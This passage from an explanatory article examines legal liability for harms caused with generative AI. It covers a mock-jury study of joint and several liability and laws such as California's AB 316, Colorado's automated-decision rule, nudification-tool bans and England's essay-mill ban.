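Jurors who learned about joint and several liability rarely changed their verdicts enough to affect who paid, although defence lawyers might worry that such jurors would invent some fault for the company so that the victim gets paid. In the last stage, the researchers explained different payment rules and showed the jurors what each verdict would cost. Only 10 of 258 verdicts then crossed the threshold at which the rule changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 when jurors had learned only about rules with no such threshold. One juror did raise the company's share of the fault from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that the story never mentioned. Overall, jurors were only about 4 percentage points more likely to end up on the side that favoured the victim.

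Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should apply joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Nevada and Oregon, which normally limit defendants to their own shares, already make an exception for some kinds of toxic pollution. The rule would protect victims when blame shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't help in the 23 verdicts where blame shifted only to the victim. The evidence is also modest, because the participants were all graduates who decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together and may not be told how their percentages translate into money.

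### Laws that choose whom to target

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was at fault. So Dean couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent produced the fraud on its own, but he could still argue that nobody would have expected it to.

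Other laws concentrate on particular parties.

| Law | Main target | What it does about the others |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Lets each defendant point to the others' fault |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Divides fault between them by how much each contributed |
| The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people | Companies that supply or use them | Leaves private users to national criminal law |
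| The US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images without consent | Requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a request, but doesn't ban the tools |
| England's 2022 ban on essay mills | People who sell or advertise essays | Makes no offence of buying one |

Colorado's rule takes effect in January 2027. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions, such as hiring, that automated technology materially influenced. It doesn't apply to fraud or sexual images, but it is a clear example of a legislature telling courts to look at both the company that built a system and the one that used it, instead of letting each blame the other.

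Britain is targeting both users and tool makers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban creating or supplying nudification tools. In Minnesota, a 2025 bill proposed penalizing companies that offer such tools up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

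The ban on essay mills in the Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 shows why legislators might target the seller even when the buyer is plainly to blame. Students who buy essays know what they are doing, and they are the ones who deceive their universities. But there are far more students than sellers, many are young, and a university can fail or expel cheats without giving them a criminal record. Parliament could therefore make selling essays a crime without implying that the students had done nothing wrong. Legislators who ban undressing apps can apply the same reasoning to 14-year-old users, while still making it a crime for adults to use them.

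Targeting sellers works best when the product has one obvious purpose. An essay mill knows that it is selling coursework, but the company behind a general chatbot usually can't tell whether a request for 2,000 words on *Macbeth* comes from a student or a theatre critic. Sellers can also move abroad, and there may be no seller, as when a man downloads a free image model and uses it at home to make a fake nude image of a colleague. He can then be held responsible only under a law against what he did.
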